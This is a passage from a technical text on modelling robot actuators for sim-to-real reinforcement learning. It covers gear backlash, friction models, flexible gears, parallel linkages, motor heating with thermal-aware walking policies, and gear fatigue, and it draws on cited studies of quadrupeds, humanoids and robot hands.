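Suppose the knee's gears have 0.5° of backlash and the lower leg is 0.35 metres long. Half a degree is 0.0087 rad, so the foot can move 3 mm while the motor stands still. An encoder on the motor's side of the gears does not detect this movement.

The simplest mechanical model of backlash splits the knee into two joints in series. The motor drives the first joint, which carries the rotor's inertia. The second joint, a passive hinge with stops at ±0.25°, connects the first to the leg. The gears transmit no torque while the hinge is between its stops, a range called the deadband.

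A policy trained without backlash can balance the robot in simulation with tiny, fast reversals of torque, because each one acts on the leg immediately. In a real gearbox, the motor has to cross the gap between the teeth after every reversal, and until it does, it moves only its own rotor. For the jitter described earlier, a torque of 10 N·m that changes sign fifty times a second, the crossing takes 3.8 milliseconds. The leg receives no torque during that time, and then the teeth collide at 4.6 rad/s. If the controller corrects for this late, hard push by reversing the torque, the correction also arrives late and hard. The joint can keep rattling between the two sides of the gap, a self-sustaining oscillation called a limit cycle.

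A steady load presses the gear teeth together on one side and hides the backlash. Backlash becomes a problem when the torque changes sign, as it does in a swinging leg or a robot standing with nearly straight knees.

Some backlash models need less computation. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025), for example, shifts the measured joint angle towards the side on which the motor is pushing and leaves the simulated mechanics unchanged. This reproduces the position error but not the collision between gear teeth.

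In a long chain of joints, the play adds up. In *Learning Whole-Body Control for a Salamander Robot*, Tian, Fu and colleagues (2026) simulated a servo-driven robot with a jointed spine and four legs. They added passive joints with 4° of free rotation where the front and rear legs meet the trunk, and kept every other joint rigid. They got the 4° figure by comparing simulated and recorded motion, so it represents the combined looseness of many parts. Without this play, the simulated front feet rose too high. The comparison covers only foot paths, so it doesn't show how much the extra joints improved the learned walk.

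Shaking that appears only on the real robot can have causes other than backlash. In *SLIM* (2025), a four-legged robot with an arm on its back sometimes shook violently when it stopped walking, but rarely did so in simulation, which did not include backlash. Hiding the arm's commands and sensor readings from the walking policy removed most of the shaking, so the gears were probably not the main cause.

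### Static friction and stick-slip

Coulomb friction is a constant torque that opposes motion. Static friction is the torque needed to start a joint moving, and it is usually larger.

A PD controller with a gain of 60 N·m/rad applies 60 N·m of torque for each radian of error. If static friction is 2 N·m, a joint at rest doesn't move until the error exceeds 2/60 = 0.033 rad, or 1.9°. The joint can therefore come to rest anywhere within 1.9° of its target, which is 12 mm at the foot. Once it is at rest, corrections by the policy have no effect if they leave the error below 1.9°. A higher gain would shrink the error, but reinforcement learning commonly uses low gains.

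Once the joint moves, friction drops, which engineers call the Stribeck effect. A common formula is

g(ω) = τ_c + (τ_s − τ_c) e^(−(ω/ω_s)²)

where τ_s is the static friction, τ_c the Coulomb friction and ω_s the speed over which the drop happens.

Suppose friction falls from 2 to 1.5 N·m as soon as the knee moves, and the target moves forward at 0.01 rad/s. Ignoring damping, the joint sticks for about 1.7 seconds, breaks loose, jumps by roughly 1° and sticks again, a cycle called stick-slip. A policy trained without friction can make it worse by moving the target further away to free the joint, then reversing when the joint overshoots.

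The textbook formula for Coulomb friction, a fixed torque against the direction of motion, works badly in a simulator. It gives no friction at standstill, and near zero speed the torque flips sign from one step to the next. Duclusaud, Passault and colleagues (2024), in *Extended Friction Models for the Physics Simulation of Servo Actuators*, treat friction as a budget instead. At each step of length Δt, the simulator does the following:

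1. It computes the motor torque τ_m and the external torque τ_e on the joint.
2. It computes the largest friction torque available at the present speed and load.
3. It computes the torque that would stop the joint within this step, −(Jω/Δt + τ_m + τ_e), where J is now the total inertia.
4. It applies that torque, cut back to the budget if necessary.

At rest, friction then cancels the other torques exactly until they exceed the budget.

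### Friction that grows with load

Loaded gear teeth press harder against each other, so their friction rises. Duclusaud and colleagues compared six formulas for the budget, from the usual Coulomb and viscous terms to an eleven-parameter version. The middle one adds the Stribeck effect and load:

budget = K_v|ω| + K_c + K_l|τ_m − τ_e| + e^(−|ω/v_s|^α) (K_c^s + K_l^s|τ_m − τ_e|)

The first two terms are viscous and Coulomb friction. The third grows with the force on the gear teeth, which is greatest when the motor and load push against each other. The last part is the extra friction at low speed.

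On four servos, the best formula reduced the error in predicted position by a factor of 1.5 to 2.9 compared with the usual one. On two-jointed arms, it more than halved the error. A nine-parameter version was the most accurate on single hobby-type servos, but the seven-parameter formula above was more accurate on the arm built from them, probably because the larger formula had overfitted. None of the formulas includes temperature.

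Friction in a small servo can come mostly from load. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, fitted the nine-parameter formula to the servo used in all 16 joints of their robot hand. The base friction was only 0.005 N·m, but friction grew by 0.42 N·m for every newton-metre of motor torque, so a test on a freely spinning servo would have missed nearly all of it.

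They used the same values for all 16 joints and varied most of these values by 10% during training. With motion capture to track the object, the real hand moved objects to 95.2% of the requested positions and orientations. The simulation also modelled delays and the voltage drop on the shared supply, so the friction formula accounts for only part of this result.

### A six-legged robot with waterproof joints

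Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of leaving static friction out of training. Their robot, Saturn Lite, has six legs, weighs 32 kg and has joints sealed against water. Static friction in its lower-leg motors averaged 0.44 N·m, nine times the value for the Unitree Go1, a popular four-legged robot. Removing the seals reduced this friction by 70%.

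The researchers trained walking policies in three ways. The first randomised inertia, damping, motor strength and other properties, but not static friction. The second replaced the joint model with an actuator network, a neural network that predicts torque from recent joint motion. The third added static friction to the randomised properties. They tested the policies in a second simulator, Webots, and on the robot.

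| Training method | In Webots | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation without static friction | Best of the three | Walked backward, fell when walking forward |
| Actuator network | Moved abnormally, then failed | Walked forward unsteadily, could not climb stairs |
| Randomisation with static friction | Jittered and jumped, but climbed stairs | Walked stably and climbed stairs |

The policy that did best in Webots, the second simulator, fell on the real robot, presumably because Webots lacked the same friction. The actuator network was limited by its training data, which came from the first policy, and that policy could only walk backward on flat ground.

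When the simulation included the measured friction from the start, the simulated robot learned to stand still. Hu and colleagues suspect that friction filtered out the small random actions through which a policy explores. Adding friction gradually to a trained policy produced one that shook so badly on the real robot that it could hardly stand. They succeeded by drawing the friction at random between zero and 1.2 times the measured value, so that some training runs had almost none.

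The study covers one robot and describes its results in words, without trial counts. It is also unclear why friction of 0.44 N·m would matter, since that is only 1% of the joint's maximum torque. One likely explanation is that Hu and colleagues measured the motors without load, and the friction was higher under a walking robot's weight. Small balance corrections also use far less than the maximum torque.

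### A small humanoid with high-ratio gears

Without gear friction, a simulated leg can absorb a landing by letting the impact bend the knee, which turns the motor backwards through the gears. A real high-ratio gear resists this back-driving, so the same command gives a stiffer landing.

Masuda and Takahashi (2022), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Compliant Bipedal Locomotion*, modelled the gear's resistance with one efficiency for the motor driving the load and another for the load driving the motor. If the gear passes on all of the motor's torque but only 70% of the load's, a motor producing 7 N·m stays still under any opposing load between 7 and 10 N·m. Their model also includes static, Coulomb and viscous friction.

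Their robot, the ROBOTIS-OP3, is 51 cm tall, weighs about 3.5 kg and has a gear ratio of 353.5. One of its tasks was to balance on a board that tilted by up to 6°. They first fitted the simulator to five seconds of squatting, trained a policy and ran it on the robot. When the policy failed, they adjusted the simulator until that policy earned similar rewards in simulation and reality, then trained again. They repeated the process three times, and counted a transfer as successful if the average reward over ten real runs exceeded 80% of the simulated value.

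| Simulator used for training | Successful transfers |
|---|---|
| With directional gear model, fitted to squats | 0 of 3 |
| With directional gear model, refitted after failure | 3 of 3 |
| Without it, fitted to squats | 0 of 3 |
| Without it, refitted after failure | 0 of 3 |
| Wide randomisation of all parameters | 0 of 3 |

The policy needed both the right equation and the right parameter values to succeed. The directional model roughly halved the error on the squat, from 0.070 to 0.037, but that alone didn't make the policy work. Walking showed the same pattern, with success in all three repetitions after refitting and in none before refitting or with randomisation, though three repetitions is a small sample.

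The real legs oscillated and the robot fell, apparently because the ground kept pushing the joints into motion when the policy needed them to stop. Refitting tended to raise the gears' backward efficiency, so the first simulator had made them too hard to back-drive. This was contrary to the usual expectation, and it suggests that too much friction in a model can be as harmful as too little.

After refitting, the policy used back-driving well. It could set each joint's stiffness as well as its target angle, and it made the ankle less stiff as weight came onto the foot. The robot crossed surfaces studded with 5 mm toy bricks, where its standard walking program failed.

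Randomisation worked on Hu and colleagues' hexapod but not on Masuda and Takahashi's humanoid. The hexapod's policy had a separate network that estimated the joint properties from ten past observations, whereas the humanoid's policy received only one to three. Masuda and Takahashi also randomised every parameter over its full search range, while most of Hu and colleagues' joint parameters stayed within 20% of a nominal value. Either difference could explain why randomisation worked only on the hexapod. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) randomises friction and torque-speed limits in a robot hand's geared fingers to cover manufacturing tolerances and changes in temperature and load.

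### Flexible gears

Gears, shafts and housings twist under load. The simplest model puts a spring between the motor and the link:

J_m q̈_m = τ_m − k(q_m − q)

J_l q̈ = k(q_m − q) + τ_e

Here q_m is the motor's angle divided by the gear ratio, q is the link's angle, J_m and J_l are their inertias at the joint, and k is the stiffness. Backlash fits into the same model if the spring produces no torque until the twist exceeds the gap.

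With a fairly low stiffness k of 2,000 N·m/rad, the example knee twists by 1.5° at its full torque of 54 N·m. If the controller holds the motor still, the lower leg vibrates against the spring at 14 Hz. A policy running at 50 Hz can excite this vibration, and an encoder on the motor barely detects it.

Researchers can also too easily blame flexibility for failures they haven't diagnosed. According to the review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), the MuJoCo Playground project blamed its failures with the LEAP hand on flex in low-cost hardware, but didn't measure the flex. Chuang and colleagues used the same type of hand with a redesigned palm that steadies the base of the thumb.

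### What the models cost in simulation speed

The most detailed common friction model, LuGre, describes what happens just before sliding. The microscopic bumps on two touching surfaces bend like bristles before they slip. In Google DeepMind's notation, the average bending z follows

ż = ω − σ₀|ω|z / g(ω)

and the friction torque is

τ = −(σ₀z + σ₁ż + σ₂ω)

where σ₀ is the stiffness of the bristles, σ₁ their damping and σ₂ the viscous friction. At a steady speed, the model reduces to the Stribeck curve plus viscous drag. Before slipping, the joint behaves like a spring.

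That spring is very stiff, typically 10⁵ to 10⁶ N·m/rad. Euler integration, the simplest numerical method, is stable only for timesteps below 2g/(σ₀|ω|). With friction g = 1.5 N·m, stiffness σ₀ = 10⁵ N·m/rad and speed ω = 10 rad/s, the limit is 3 microseconds, so the simulator would have to split a 5-millisecond step into about 1,700 smaller ones. MuJoCo's `dcmotor` avoids this by solving the bristle equation exactly over each step, assuming the speed stays constant.

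The exact solution stabilises the bristle equation, but the stiff spring still acts on the joint. The example leg on this spring has a natural frequency of about 600 rad/s, so a resting joint may chatter with a time step of 5 milliseconds. The bristles also slip after 0.000015 rad, which is too small for most joint encoders to measure. For walking robots, the torque budget is usually the better choice.

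The table gives rough timesteps for the example knee with ordinary explicit integration. Randomisation helps only once the model includes the effect, as with the voltage limit.

| Effect | Kind of omission | What randomisation can cover | Timestep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotor inertia | Dynamics | Error in the inertia | 5 ms |
| Friction as a torque budget | Dynamics | Differences between joints, slow drift | 5 ms |
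| Flexible gears | Dynamics | Uncertain stiffness | Below 4 ms |
| Backlash as a second joint | Dynamics | Width of the gap | About 1 ms |
| LuGre friction with Euler steps | Dynamics | Uncertain friction levels | 3 µs |
| Motor limits behind a linkage | Limit | Uncertain motor strength | 5 ms |

Friction and backlash also change as the gears wear, which makes their present values missing states over a robot's lifetime.

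### Parallel linkages

Many humanoids have their knee and ankle motors higher up the leg and drive the joints through rods, which makes the feet lighter. Simulators usually replace this closed linkage with a simple chain of joints, each driven by its own imaginary motor.

Lutz, De Matteïs and colleagues (2025), in *Control of Humanoid Robots with Parallel Mechanisms using Kinematic Actuation Models*, keep the simple chain but calculate what the real motors would have to do:

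q̇_m = A(q) q̇,  τ = A(q)ᵀ τ_m

The matrix A acts as a gear ratio that changes with posture. In their robot's knee, the ratio rises as the leg approaches fully bent or fully straight, so the joint gains torque and loses speed.

A box limit, which caps the torque about each axis separately, fits poorly when two motors share a joint. In a simplified ankle, the pitch torque is the sum of the two motor torques and the roll torque is their difference. If each motor can produce 20 N·m, the ankle can reach 40 N·m in pitch or in roll, but not both together. A box of 40 by 40 N·m would allow combinations that require 40 N·m from one motor, twice its limit. A box of 20 by 20 N·m is safe, but it halves the maximum torque about each axis.

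Lutz and colleagues found the same problem with joint angles. In simulation, ankle limits tight enough to exclude every impossible posture also ruled out postures needed for rough ground and stairs. Limits on the motor angles matched the real range much better. For a walk on flat ground at 0.7 m/s, though, the simple and detailed models gave similar results.

The linkage also changes how rotor inertia acts. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a four-legged robot whose second leg motor sets the lower leg's angle relative to the trunk. When the hip turns and the knee angle stays fixed, both motors must turn. Each motor has a reflected inertia of 0.0162 kg·m², so the hip's should be 0.0324 kg·m², but a simulator that assigns one motor to each joint gives it half that. Such a simulator also omits the coupling that makes accelerating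 one joint load the other.

Adding these terms and the inertia of the rods reduced the error in predicted joint position by 80.9% in a test of a single leg off the ground. When the robot walked in circles, the gap between simulation and reality fell from 17.3% to 9.9%.

The alternative is to simulate the closed linkage itself, as Tanaka, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did in *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation*. Their model of the small humanoid BRUCE includes the postures in which a linkage locks up or loses control of the joint. It can also represent backlash by making the constraint that closes the loop weak inside a small deadband and stiff outside it. They compared their learned policy with a conventional controller, not with a policy trained on a simplified leg, so the benefit of simulating the full linkage remains unmeasured.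 Hong and colleagues object that the behaviour of such a loop depends on solver settings that have no direct physical counterpart and are therefore hard to choose from measurements of the robot.

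## Adding motor heat

Holding a crouch at 27 N·m produces 90 watts of heat in the example knee's motor, which becomes too hot to continue within minutes. Most simulators don't track motor temperature, although doing so takes only one equation per motor. Training a policy to keep its motors cool is much harder, because motors warm up over minutes and a training episode lasts seconds.

### The one-node model

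The simplest thermal model treats the motor as one lump of metal at temperature T. The winding heats it with i²R watts. It loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the room, whose temperature is T_a:

C dT/dt = i²R − (T − T_a)/R_th

The heat capacity C is the energy that warms the motor by one degree. The thermal resistance R_th is the temperature difference that drives one watt out of the motor. Under a steady current, the motor warms until the loss equals the heating, so its final temperature is

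T_final = T_a + R_th i²R

A motor that starts at room temperature approaches this value as

T(t) = T_a + R_th i²R (1 − e^(−t/t_th)),  t_th = R_th C

where t_th is the thermal time constant, the time in which the motor covers about 63% of the way.

Suppose the example knee has a thermal resistance of 1 K/W, a heat capacity of 420 J/K and a temperature limit of 85 °C, in a room at 25 °C. The heat capacity is realistic, since Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, found 421 J/K for each actuator of a Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot. Holding 27 N·m takes 15 amperes. At that current, the knee heats toward 115 °C with a time constant of 7 minutes and passes its limit after 7.7 minutes.

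The real knee heats up faster because copper's resistance rises by about 0.39% per degree. At 85 °C, the same 15 amperes produce 111 watts of heat instead of 90, and the knee reaches the limit after 6.1 minutes. At the full 30 amperes, each extra degree adds 1.4 watts of heating but only 1 watt of cooling, so the temperature never levels off. The motor passes 85 °C after 68 seconds and continues to warm at an increasing rate.

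The model also gives the torque the knee can hold indefinitely. At 85 °C the motor sheds 60 watts of heat, which allows a current of 11 amperes and a torque of 19.8 N·m, little more than a third of the knee's 54 N·m peak. This continuous torque depends on air temperature and drops to 18.1 N·m in a 35 °C room. *RAIPAL* (2026), which describes a humanoid arm, uses the same calculation to set a continuous power limit for each joint.

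Motor heating grows with the square of the torque, so average torque underestimates heating when the torque varies. A gait that needs 54 N·m for a quarter of each stride and none for the rest averages 13.5 N·m, but it heats the motor as much as a steady 27 N·m. A thermal model that updates less often than the physics should therefore receive the root-mean-square torque since its last update.

Ongan and colleagues used a rougher substitute for their monkey-bar humanoid. For each of 18 weaker joints, they track a number between 0 and 1 that rises in proportion to torque and decays over time, at rates based on failures of the real robot. Holding any torque above 8 N·m eventually brings the number to 1. Because it rises with torque and not with torque squared, short, hard pulls raise it about as much as a gentle hold with the same average torque, although the pulls produce more heat.

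A one-node model underestimates how fast the motor's copper windings heat up in short bursts. According to *RAIPAL*, the model predicts how long a joint can work at low and moderate loads, where heat has time to spread into the housing and the arm. At high loads, the copper warms first. If the knee's copper alone has a heat capacity of 40 J/K, full current initially warms it by 9 °C per second, while the one-node model predicts less than 1 °C per second. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) warns that peak torque specifications often refer to bursts of under half a second. Some data sheets list separate thermal resistances from winding to housing and from housing to air, which are a good starting point for a two-node model.

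### How heat changes the motor's limits

A hot winding needs more voltage for the same current. At 85 °C, the knee motor's winding resistance is 0.49 ohm instead of 0.4, and the highest speed at which the knee can produce full torque falls from 20 to 18.4 rad/s.

Thermal derating has a larger effect. Google DeepMind describes it with two temperatures. Below the first, the drive allows the full rated current. Between the two, it lowers the limit smoothly, and above the second it allows only a safe current. Suppose the knee's drive cuts the limit in a straight line from 30 amperes at 70 °C to 11 amperes at 85 °C. Above 82 °C, the knee can no longer get the 15 amperes it needs to hold the crouch, so the robot starts to sink after 5.7 minutes. Some robots shut down instead, as the Go2 does when any motor reaches about 86 °C.

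The simulator applies derating when it clips torque to the torque-speed envelope. After each thermal update, the code recalculates the resistance and current limit and uses both to set the torque bounds. In MuJoCo's `dcmotor`, the user has to add the code that updates the current limit.

### Why short episodes hide the problem

In a 20-second episode, the knee holding 27 N·m warms by about 4 °C. If every episode starts at room temperature, the robot never comes near a temperature limit, however badly it loads its motors.

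Making the episode longer doesn't help much. Reaching 85 °C takes about six minutes, or 18,000 decisions for a policy that runs fifty times a second, and the learning algorithm has to identify which of them caused the heating (the credit assignment problem). Training also discounts later rewards. With a typical discount of 1% per step, a penalty two seconds away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and a penalty six minutes away counts for almost nothing.

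Penalizing temperature within a short episode gives a very weak signal. Ségas and colleagues calculate that 10 watts more heat in a Go2 motor raises its temperature by half a degree in 20 seconds, but raises its steady-state temperature by about 20 degrees.

Penalising the motors' total heat or energy is no substitute for tracking each motor's temperature, because one hot motor is enough to stop the robot. Suppose one gait puts 90 watts of heat into one of four identical knee motors and 10 watts into each of the others, 120 watts in all. A second gait puts 35 watts into each, 140 watts in all. The first gait would incur the smaller energy penalty, but with resistance held constant, its hottest knee motor would settle at 115 °C, compared with 60 °C for every knee motor in the second.

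Real robots concentrate heat in this way. Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, found that rolling on wheels overheated their robot's hips. The legs gradually spread apart as it drove, which apparently increased the load on those joints. The team trained a policy that occasionally lifts the robot's feet to reset the hips, and the robot covered a 2.8-kilometre route without having to stop because of overheating. This fix needed no thermal model, but someone had to notice which joint was hot and guess why.

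### Penalising fast warming near the limit

Disney's robot of the snowman Olaf has a heavy head on a slim neck inside a warm costume. To protect the neck motors, Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, gave the policy their temperatures and penalised it for breaking the condition

dT/dt ≤ γ (T_max − T)

This rule comes from control barrier functions, a method that keeps a system inside a safe region by limiting how fast it may approach the edge. The closer the motor is to T_max, the more slowly it may warm, and above T_max it has to cool. The constant γ sets how strict the rule is. Here the rule is applied only as a reward penalty, so the policy can still break it.

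Without the penalty, a neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds while Olaf looked up and turned his head. With the penalty, the same motor averaged 77.3 °C at the end of an hour, just under the 80 °C limit. When the motor was near the limit, the policy briefly used more torque to bring the head closer to level, where holding it takes less torque.

*Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to all twelve leg motors of a Unitree A1. Because neighbouring motors warm one another, it models the motors, the computer and the surrounding air as a network of thermal nodes. The policy receives all twelve motor temperatures.

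The starting temperature matters a lot in this method. With γ = 0.03 per second, the example knee can warm without penalty by up to 1.8 °C per second at room temperature, 0.3 °C per second at 75 °C and 0.03 °C per second at 84 °C. Even full torque warms it by only 0.86 °C per second at room temperature, so an episode that starts cool produces no penalty, whatever the policy does. Qian and colleagues started many episodes close to their 60 °C limit, and some as much as 10 °C above it. They also added payloads and steady pushes, because an unloaded robot rarely gets that hot.

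A policy trained without the temperature reward overheated the real robot's front-left knee in about 7 minutes when the robot carried a 3 kg load at 1 m/s. With the thermal policy, the robot walked for about 27 minutes, until the battery was empty, and every motor stayed below 60 °C. In simulation, the thermal policy kept the robot's body higher and pitched it further, so the same joint torque produced more force against the ground.

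But Qian and colleagues report that the policy also walks this cautiously when its motors are cool, which hampers it on steep slopes and stairs. The reward may be part of the reason. To limit the influence of the starting temperature, they clip the temperature in the condition to a band of 55 to 65 °C, so a colder motor counts as being at 55 °C. With a similar band of 80 to 90 °C, the example knee would incur a penalty for warming faster than 0.15 °C per second at any temperature up to 80 °C. Holding 27 N·m at room temperature warms it by 0.21 °C per second, which is over that limit. Once the knee passed 67 °C, it would be warming slowly enough to avoid the penalty, which would return at about 81 °C.

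Ségas and colleagues make a related objection to any reward based on how fast a motor warms. The same gait heats a cold motor quickly but barely heats one near its final temperature, so the reward depends on the motor's temperature at the start of the episode as well as on the quality of the gait.

### Adding a corrective policy

Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, blame the caution on the use of one network for two very different styles of walking. They first trained an ordinary policy on slopes, stairs and obstacles, with no thermal terms, and froze it. They then trained a second policy, which receives the motor temperatures and adds a correction to each target angle:

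target angle = default angle + first policy's action + correction

One reward term penalises the size of the corrections, keeping them small while the motors are cool. Another penalises warming, with a weight that Wan and colleagues describe as nearly zero at low temperatures and rising exponentially above about 50 °C. Their printed formula differs from this description, keeping the weight constant below 60 °C and increasing it only above that temperature, so it is worth checking before reuse.

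For comparison, the team trained a single policy with the same thermal reward. On difficult terrain it ended up standing still, which keeps the motors cool, so they trained it on nearly flat ground instead. Its poor results on stairs are therefore weak evidence against single policies in general.

In simulation, with motors starting at 30 °C, the two-part policy crossed stairs and slopes about as well as the ordinary policy. When the motors started at 58 °C, they overheated in about 70% of trials with the ordinary policy and in fewer than 10% with the two-part policy. But the two-part policy left the planned path in about 70% of the stair trials and 45% of the slope trials. It kept the motors cool partly by turning away from the climb, so the lower overheating rate overstates its benefit to an operator who needs the robot to reach the top of the stairs.

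The outdoor test used an A1 carrying a 3 kg load on a 650-metre route over grass, cobbles, slopes and stairs. With the ordinary policy, a motor overheated after about 5 minutes, before the halfway point. With the single thermal policy, the robot fell while going down some stairs. With the two-part policy, it finished in about 13 minutes and all its motors stayed below 50 °C. That run therefore didn't test the higher temperatures at which the simulated robot had drifted off course.

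### Penalising the temperature a gait leads to

Ségas and colleagues use a reward that penalises the temperatures the motors would eventually reach if the robot kept walking in the same way, rather than their current temperatures, which change slowly. The present gait determines these final temperatures, so they respond to a change of gait within one stride. The policy doesn't receive any temperatures, and the starting temperature has no effect on the reward.

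The calculation needs a thermal model of the whole robot, which here has 13 nodes, one for each of the Go2's 12 actuators and one for the body. Each actuator node receives heat from the winding, from friction in proportion to joint speed, and from electronics that draw power even at rest. It loses heat to the air, faster when the robot moves, and exchanges heat with the nodes it touches. This exchange is strongest between the thigh and calf motors, which sit side by side. The team fitted the model to two runs of more than four hours each. On other runs, including some on a second robot, the model's typical error was below 1 °C.

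In matrix form the network reads

C dT/dt = −A T + b

where T now lists the 13 temperatures and C the heat capacities. A contains the cooling and conduction terms, along with the effect of temperature on winding resistance, and b contains the heat sources and the air temperature. When the temperatures have settled, the left side is zero, so

A T_final = b

This is a set of 13 linear equations, which a computer solves in microseconds.

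A smaller case shows how it works. Suppose two of the example motors sit side by side, and half a watt flows between them for each degree of difference. One produces 90 watts and the other none. With constant resistance, their temperature rises θ₁ and θ₂ satisfy

1.5 θ₁ − 0.5 θ₂ = 90
−0.5 θ₁ + 1.5 θ₂ = 0

In the solution, the working motor settles at 92.5 °C (67.5 degrees above the room) instead of 115 °C, and its idle neighbour warms to 47.5 °C (22.5 degrees above the room).

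During training, the simulator does the following at each step:

1. It averages the squared torque and the speed of each joint over roughly the last second.
2. It solves the 13 equations for air at 30 °C, using the commanded walking speed. If it used the actual speed, the policy could earn reward by running faster than commanded to improve its cooling.
3. It rescales each motor's final temperature so that 40 °C becomes 0 and 80 °C becomes 1, and sets anything below 40 °C to 0.
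4. It combines the twelve results x_i into one penalty, ((1/12) Σ x_i²⁰)^(1/20).

The last formula is a soft maximum, because raising the values to the 20th power makes the largest dominate. If eleven motors would settle at 50 °C and one at 80 °C, the penalty is 0.88. Cooling the hot motor by 4 °C lowers the penalty by 0.09, while cooling one of the others by the same amount has practically no effect. With an average, both changes would lower the penalty equally. A true maximum would depend on only one motor at a time, and a penalty on the differences between motors would let the policy score better by heating the cool ones.

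The team added the penalty after 5,000 training iterations, when the policy could already handle the terrain. They also removed the reward for body height, but the robot still learned to stand on straighter legs, as ANYmal had under an energy penalty.

The three studies report the following times on real robots.

| Study | Robot, load and ground | Ordinary policy | Thermal policy | What ended the thermal run |
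|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | A1, 3 kg, flat | 7 min | 27 min | Empty battery |
| Wan and colleagues | A1, 3 kg, mixed | 5 min | 13 min | End of the route |
| Ségas and colleagues | Go2, 5 kg, flat | 19 min | 174 min | Empty battery |
| Ségas and colleagues | Go2, no load, factory circuit | 111 min | 193 min | Empty battery |

The robots, loads and ordinary policies differ between rows, so the rows should not be read as a ranking. On flat ground, the Go2 covered 10.0 km with the thermal policy, compared with 1.1 km with the ordinary one, and its hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the shutdown temperature. The room was 4 °C warmer for the thermal policy, which makes the result slightly more impressive. Power draw fell from 244 to 142 watts. On the factory circuit, which included a steep staircase and a ramp, the robot completed 47 laps instead of 25, and no motor exceeded 64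 °C.

The jump from 19 to 174 minutes makes the method look better than it would against a simpler remedy. Ségas and colleagues also trained a policy with an extra penalty on squared torque, as large as it could be without spoiling the walk on some terrain. In simulation, with the 5 kg load at 1 m/s, the hottest motor would settle at these temperatures:

| Training | Hottest final temperature |
|---|---|
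| Ordinary policy | 131 °C |
| With largest squared-torque penalty | 80 °C |
| With thermal penalty, as used on the robot | 72 °C |
| With thermal penalty, 1.5 times stronger | 67 °C |

The squared-torque penalty achieves most of the temperature reduction and, in simulation, keeps the robot below its 86 °C shutdown. The remaining 8 degrees of reduction may still matter, because the real robot with this load ran almost 5 degrees hotter than in simulation. The team reports no endurance run with the squared-torque policy, so we don't know whether the robot would also have run until its battery was empty. The penalty is the obvious thing to try first for an engineer without a thermal model.

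In simulation, the thermal penalty raised the error in walking speed on stairs by 18 to 19%, or about 0.02 to 0.03 m/s at a commanded 0.8 m/s. The squared-torque penalty had a similar effect, so the cause is probably lower torque in general. On uphill slopes, the thermal policy ended up 20% closer to its target position than the ordinary one.

The method assumes that the robot will keep doing what it is doing now. A one-second leap at full torque warms the example knee by less than 1 °C, but the formula would predict a final temperature hundreds of degrees too high. The method therefore suits patrols and deliveries better than acrobatics. Also, a policy without temperature inputs cannot time demanding movements for when the motors are cool.

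The linear solve also fails when the motor heats faster than it can cool. For the example knee at a sustained 30 amperes, it returns a large negative temperature, which step 3 would turn into a penalty of zero. An implementation should check for this and apply a large penalty instead.

### Torque caps and cooling hardware

Before these learned policies, engineers mostly handled heat with a thermal model inside the controller. The controller estimates each motor's temperature and lowers its torque limit before it overheats, or moves the robot into a posture that lets the motors cool. Ségas and colleagues cite examples going back to 2008, including a climbing robot. Most of these robots were fixed in place or moved slowly. A robot arm with a lower torque limit works more slowly, but a walking robot may need the missing torque to catch itself on its next step.

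Better cooling lowers thermal resistance, and the example knee could hold 27 N·m indefinitely if its thermal resistance fell from 1 to 0.54 K/W. Extra metal that adds only heat capacity would delay reaching the temperature limit but not prevent it. In *The Open Ant* (2026), a heat sink kept a small research robot's motors below their 80 °C cutoff while the robot, under a heavy load, pushed against stalled joints for an hour. A lighter version with weaker motors and no heat sink lost a knee motor after about 30 minutes.

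Liquid cooling can remove more heat, but it adds weight, uses power and costs money. The humanoid Lightning, made by the phone company Honor, ran the Beijing half-marathon in April 2026 in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record. Scientific American (2026) reports that its motors used a liquid-cooling system adapted from the company's phones. AMDT Lab's *Development of Integrated Liquid Cooling Joint Actuators for Humaniod Robot Applications* lists Tiangong, another robot in the race, as using similar technology. A thermal model fitted to an uncooled version of such a robot would allow far too little motor load, while one fitted with the pump running would allow too much if the pump failed.

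## Adding wear and fatigue

A hot motor cools down when it rests, but a worn gear does not recover. Gears can fail from overload, when a single blow exceeds a part's strength and breaks it, or from gradual damage, when thousands or millions of loads, each harmless alone, crack the part or rub its surface away. A limit on peak load can prevent overloads, but the simulator has to track gradual damage as a state.

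Strain-wave gears, common in robot arms, suffer both wear and fatigue. In these gears, an oval bearing called the wave generator turns inside a thin, flexible toothed cup and presses it against a rigid toothed ring. *Comprehensive Analysis of Major Fault-to-Failure Mechanisms in Harmonic Drives* (Guida, Bertolino and colleagues, 2024) examines the gears in the UR5, a widely used arm. A collision can make the teeth of a turning gear skip, and an excessive load on a stationary gear can buckle the cup. Ordinary use wears down the teeth, pits their surfaces and makes cracks grow. Particles from the pits get into the grease and speed up wear in the rest of the gear.

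### Fatigue and load cycles

Fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated load. To measure it, engineers load samples of a material at several stress levels and record how many cycles each survives. The result is a stress-life curve, which often follows Basquin's law:

N = a S^(−b)

N is the number of cycles to failure, S is the stress amplitude (half the difference between the highest and lowest stress), and a and b are constants of the material. If b is 6, a 12% increase in stress halves the life.

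Miner's rule adds up the damage from loads of different sizes:

D = Σ n_k / N_k

Here n_k is the number of cycles at stress level k, and N_k is the number that would cause failure at that level alone. The part should fail when D reaches 1. In practice, identical parts fail at different values of D. The order of large and small loads also affects when a part fails, but the rule does not account for it.

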